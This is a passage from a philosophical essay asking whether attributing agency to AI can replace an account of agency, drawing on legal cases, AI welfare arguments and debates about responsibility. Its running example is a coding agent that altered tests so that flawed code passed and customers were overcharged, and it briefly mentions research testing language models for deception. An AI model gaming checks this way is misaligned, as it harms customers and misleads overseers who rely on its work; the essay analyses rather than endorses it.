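Timaite and Castelle hold that agency depends on how people treat one another. They borrow an account from linguistic anthropology that divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility includes controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the behaviour, and can treat the agent as having a right or a duty to behave that way. Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s and found that all of them mentioned control, but only one included any kind of accountability.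 They ask whether you would accept a gift from an AI agent and then feel that you owed it a gift in return. If the idea sounds absurd, they think, people don't yet treat these systems as agents in the way that matters.

In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay make a narrower proposal about law. They argue that legal intent has never simply described a person's state of mind. In a 1954 Virginia case, Zehmer signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably led the buyer to believe he was serious. US statutes also recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without a person reviewing them, and courts can convict a company of a crime although it has no mind of its own. Gervais and Nay conclude that courts could treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and attribute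 it to the people or companies behind the system. They neither propose making the system a legal person nor claim that it is conscious.

These accounts disagree about the coding agent. Soltanzadeh would presumably call it an agent, since its edit affects what customers pay. Timaite and Castelle would not, as long as nobody expects it to answer for the edit. Gervais and Nay could treat the edit as intentional in a contract dispute but not in a criminal trial. We can choose between these public criteria only by saying what we want the attribution for.

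### Prediction and practical knowledge

Attributing agency can largely replace an account of what agents are when the goal is prediction. With Dennett's intentional stance and the formal tests based on it, the user can predict what the coding agent will do without deciding whether it wants anything.

A person can still go wrong by attributing too little agency. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, points out that we tend to recognise agents by features such as a body and movement that starts by itself. A runner who meets a growling dog notices these features and slows down or changes her route. A system that recommends videos has no body and does nothing until someone opens the app, but it may have learned to keep people watching for as long as possible. A user who meant to be asleep by eleven may still be watching at one, without ever having thought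 that the system might have a goal that conflicts with hers. Crook would advise looking at how a system learns and what its developers trained it to achieve. These are still public criteria, though an ordinary user may not be able to check them.

The example also raises a problem for Soltanzadeh. He says that something is an agent because people perceive it as one, but also that what counts is its influence on them. The recommender influences people who don't perceive it as an agent. If he calls it an agent anyway, its effects make it one, and attribution plays no part in his account.

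In *An Agent or a Tool?*, Holtgrave argues that attributing agency to AI usually shows that we don't know how to use it. He accepts that one can describe AI systems as agents, but asks whether we should when a person is also involved. Suppose a painter buys a robot that follows her orders. At first its pictures often surprise her. Over time she learns how to phrase her instructions and what to expect, until the robot is as much a part of her technique as her brushes. A stranger who watches them work will say that the robot made the painting, while the painter will say she did, and Holtgrave thinks the stranger would agree with her if he knew what she knows.

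Holtgrave suspects that we wrongly attribute agency to AI systems when they don't do what we want. The system may not be acting on wants of its own, since the user may simply be misusing it. Similarly, if someone dries their hair with a toaster and it catches fire, the toaster's agency is a bad explanation. Holtgrave also answers the objection that nobody understands how AI systems work inside. A photographer can learn what her camera will do without knowing the physics, and an artist who throws dice to choose a colour is still the only agent involved, even though she can't control how they land.

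This is a plausible account of many surprises. The shop's user might learn to write "find out why the total is wrong, and don't touch the tests", after which she would have no more trouble and would probably stop complaining that the agent cheats. But learning how to brief a careless junior programmer would have the same result, and the programmer would have been an agent all along. So knowing how to get what you want from something doesn't show that it isn't an agent. Holtgrave could reply that the programmer is an agent in the full sense, like the user, whereas his argument is about things that are agents only in some weaker sense. That is fair, but it means we need to know which sense applies to the coding agent before we can use his argument.

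Practical knowledge may also include knowledge of aims. A rider rides better if she knows that her horse is afraid of plastic bags and wants to get back to the stable. If an experienced user's skill consists partly in knowing what the coding agent tends to aim at, her knowledge makes the attribution of aims more accurate rather than replacing it.

### Who answers for the altered tests?

Suppose that 500 customers each pay £2 too much before anyone notices that the coding agent changed the test. The shop is the obvious party to repay the £1,000, since it took the money. It might then ask the user why she didn't look at the edit, or complain to the company that sold it the system. To settle these claims, it is enough to know who received the money, who put the system to work, and who could have checked it, without finding out whether the coding agent had desires.

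Hipólito (2026) would replace the metaphysical debate with an account of accountability based on giving reasons, overseeing systems and putting things right. She thinks authority stays with the people and institutions that have the power to act, correct and justify, and that the label "Agentic AI" hides the choices they made. The shop's owner, for example, could tell customers that "our AI agent made a mistake" when he had decided to save money on checking its work.

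Timaite and Castelle call something similar "agency washing". They fear that if the law made AI agents persons, companies could avoid liability for what their products do. Even without such a law, people can avoid responsibility by blaming a machine. Striano, in *Can Artificial Agents Act?*, mentions the Dutch scandal in which the tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, falsely accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, after which the government resigned. He finds it paradoxical for a court to condemn an algorithm. But he doubts that the builders are always responsible for what a learning system does, and points out that we don't hold his own parents or teachers responsible for what he writes.

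The comparison with parents is weaker than it looks. The coding agent's builders can test a thousand copies of it before release and withdraw it when it makes a mistake, but Striano's parents can't do that with him. More importantly, he is an adult who can answer for his own work. Perhaps nobody has to answer for the edit if the coding agent can't and its builders don't have to.

Waltermann, a legal scholar at Maastricht, considers it a misconception that the risk of people hiding behind AI systems means we should never hold those systems legally responsible. There is good reason to agree with her, because the law can hold two parties answerable for one act. If a delivery driver runs over someone's bicycle on his round, his employer usually has to pay, although nobody doubts that the driver is an agent. So calling the coding agent an agent doesn't have to excuse the shop. A rule that made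 the system *alone* answerable would excuse the shop, and customers would then get nothing back, because the system has no money.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List compares AI systems to companies, which also pursue goals and affect people without being human. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if engineers have built them to work as moral agents, or if someone has agreed to take on the liability. The second option doesn't require settling whether the system is an agent.

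Fisher hopes that fictions can fill such gaps too. In his example, a psychiatrist prescribes the wrong drug on the advice of an AI system that both he and his patient trusted. Fisher thinks that if everyone had understood the system was a fictional carer, they would have been less inclined to treat it as an oracle, and the psychiatrist and the health service would have taken responsibility for its advice. That understanding could well help. But the patient needs real compensation from an institution, and a rule making hospitals liable for their software would provide it whether or not anyone regarded the software as a fictional carer.

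Public criteria therefore seem to be enough for compensation, but blame also depends on what someone knew and meant to do. If a human programmer had hidden the overcharge, we would want to know whether she understood what the test was for. Tollon's proposal doesn't let us appeal to her agency to answer this. We normally find out whether a defendant was acting or sleepwalking in order to decide whether he is responsible. If we ascribe agency to him only because we hold him responsible, we can't also hold him responsible because he acted. Tollon could say that we settle both questions together, by working out which explanation of the event makes most sense, but then the answer has to depend partly on facts about the defendant that night. His proposal also leaves out cats, which act although nobody holds them responsible.

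The same point limits what Gervais and Nay can show from criminal law. They observe that courts infer intent from conduct and circumstances because they can't look inside a defendant's head. But if a jury concludes that a woman meant to poison her husband because she bought arsenic and lied about it, the jury is using evidence to find out what she intended, and it could be wrong. When a court says that a company intended something, it may be making a legal classification, more like the ruling on tomatoes. Courts could classify AI systems in the same way without settling whether the systems intend anything, which is all the proposal needs.

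### Agency as a ground of moral status

Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that we could wrong *it* and not just its owner. Most philosophers who discuss this look to consciousness, and especially to the capacity to suffer. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), argue that agency may be another route. Their argument about it runs roughly as follows:

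1. Robust agency may be enough for moral status, even without consciousness.
2. Certain kinds of planning, reasoning and choosing between actions may be enough for robust agency.
3. Some AI systems may have these capacities in the near future.
4. So there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon have moral status, and their developers should start preparing for it.

They use "robust agency" to mean more than pursuing a target, as a thermostat does. A system would at least have to set and pursue goals through its own beliefs, desires and intentions. More demanding versions would also require it to reflect on these states or assess them rationally. They don't claim that any present system has moral status, or that the first premise is certainly true.

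The first premise rests on the idea that anything with aims of its own can have them frustrated, and that this is perhaps bad for it. The usual objection is that frustration matters only to someone who can feel it. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini reply that on one leading theory of wellbeing, your life goes better when you get what you want, whether or not you feel anything as a result. They argue that if some AI systems have desires, the theory implies that things can go well or badly for them. To see why someone might accept this, suppose a novelist wants people to read her last book after she dies, and her publisher burns the manuscript instead. She will never feel the loss, but many people would say that he has wronged her. Still, she was once conscious and cared about the book, so the case doesn't show that a system which has never felt anything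 could have interests.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called this line of research premature and dangerous in an August 2025 essay. He urged companies not to build systems that *seem* conscious, because people would campaign for the rights of things that feel nothing. He and Long's group disagree about what to do, but both rely on a difference between seeming to have interests and having them, so neither could accept that attribution is all there is.

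I think they are right. A being's interests can partly depend on how others treat it. A teenager has an interest in what her classmates say about her because their opinion affects her life. But she doesn't have interests *because* others believe she does. Into the 1980s, surgeons sometimes operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed newborns barely felt pain. That belief didn't spare the babies the pain. And if attribution made something an agent, and agency gave it moral status, a company could create a being with interests by advertising its software as an agent, then remove those interests by calling it a tool.

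John Danaher's ethical behaviourism uses behaviour as a public criterion for moral status. If a robot consistently behaves like beings whose moral status we already accept, he thinks we should accept the robot's status too. Fisher objects that mental states cause behaviour and so can't be identical with it. That would refute the claim that moral status *consists* in behaviour, but Danaher treats behaviour as evidence that gives us sufficient reason to believe something has moral status. This may be a sensible policy if we are worried about overlooking a being that can be harmed, but it leaves open the metaphysical question of what the behaviour is evidence of.

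A defender of attribution could limit the view to prediction and responsibility, and leave moral status to a theory of consciousness or interests. This would be reasonable, but the defender would have to give up the argument's second premise for questions of moral status, which are among the most important.

### What is a mistaken attribution mistaken about?

The trouble with moral status is one case of a general problem. In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen presented a mechanical figure that beat most of its opponents at chess. Some spectators believed that the machine chose its own moves. They were wrong, because a chess player hidden in the cabinet was choosing them. But if attribution made something an agent, and everyone in the room attributed the moves to the machine, the spectators could not have been wrong.

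An attribution of agency can also be mistaken when a system meets the criteria that people have agreed on. An octopus's tentacles meet Floridi and Sanders's three conditions, but *From AI to Octopi and Back* argues that they are not agents, because we can make sense of what a tentacle does only as part of what the whole octopus is doing. We can make that judgment only because we have some idea of agency that the three conditions don't capture.

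Timaite and Castelle themselves rely on the idea that attributions can be mistaken. They criticize researchers who test language models for deception, comparing these researchers to the witch-doctors of the Azande, a central African people whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied in the 1920s. In their view, the researchers assume from the start that a model can have hidden intentions, then use experiments to divine what they are. Yet Timaite and Castelle also say that language models *are* agents for these researchers, because the researchers ascribe the necessary qualities to them. If ascribing those qualities is enough, it is hard to see what the researchers have got wrong.

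Timaite and Castelle could answer that agency depends on the settled practice of a whole society, and that our society doesn't hold language models answerable for what they do. That answer allows a few researchers to be mistaken. But the Azande had a settled practice of holding witches answerable for illness and death. When an oracle named a man, people treated him as having caused his neighbour's illness, and he might even apologise, although he hadn't made anyone ill by witchcraft.

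Interpretivists have a better reply, which is that an attribution is mistaken when it doesn't fit the pattern in a thing's behaviour over a wide enough range of situations. A broken toaster may seem stubborn for one morning, but nobody can predict what it will do next by asking what it wants. The chess machine would have stopped playing if someone had taken the man out of the cabinet. This reply explains both mistakes without assuming anything about inner feelings, but it gives up the idea that attribution can replace an account of agency. If agents are the things whose behaviour fits such a pattern, that is an account of what agents are, and Block's machine that looks up every answer is still a problem for it.

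Pragmatists reply that an attribution is mistaken when it stops serving our purposes. Believing that the chess machine was choosing its moves, for example, would not have helped spectators who wanted to build one of their own. This reply explains why we care about such mistakes, but useful beliefs can be false. A father might tell his daughter that the sea wants to grab her, and the belief may keep her on the beach for years, even though the sea doesn't want anything. A pragmatist can say that the belief will eventually fail her. That is probably true, but it will fail because of what the sea is like, and the sea was like that before anyone had a purpose in describing it.

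The pragmatist's reply is even weaker when the people making the attributions gain from getting them wrong. A factory farm may run more smoothly if its workers think of the pigs as machines. If the only test is whether the belief serves the workers' purposes, they have made no mistake. A pragmatist will want to count the pigs' purposes too, but then she has to know that pigs have purposes and machines don't, which is the question she hoped to avoid.

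Pragmatism works best for statuses that people are free to create. A court that treats the coding agent's edit as intentional so that customers can get refunds is only deciding how the law will deal with the edit, so it isn't wrong about the system. But the shop's user would be mistaken to take the ruling as a reason to think that the system meant to overcharge anyone.
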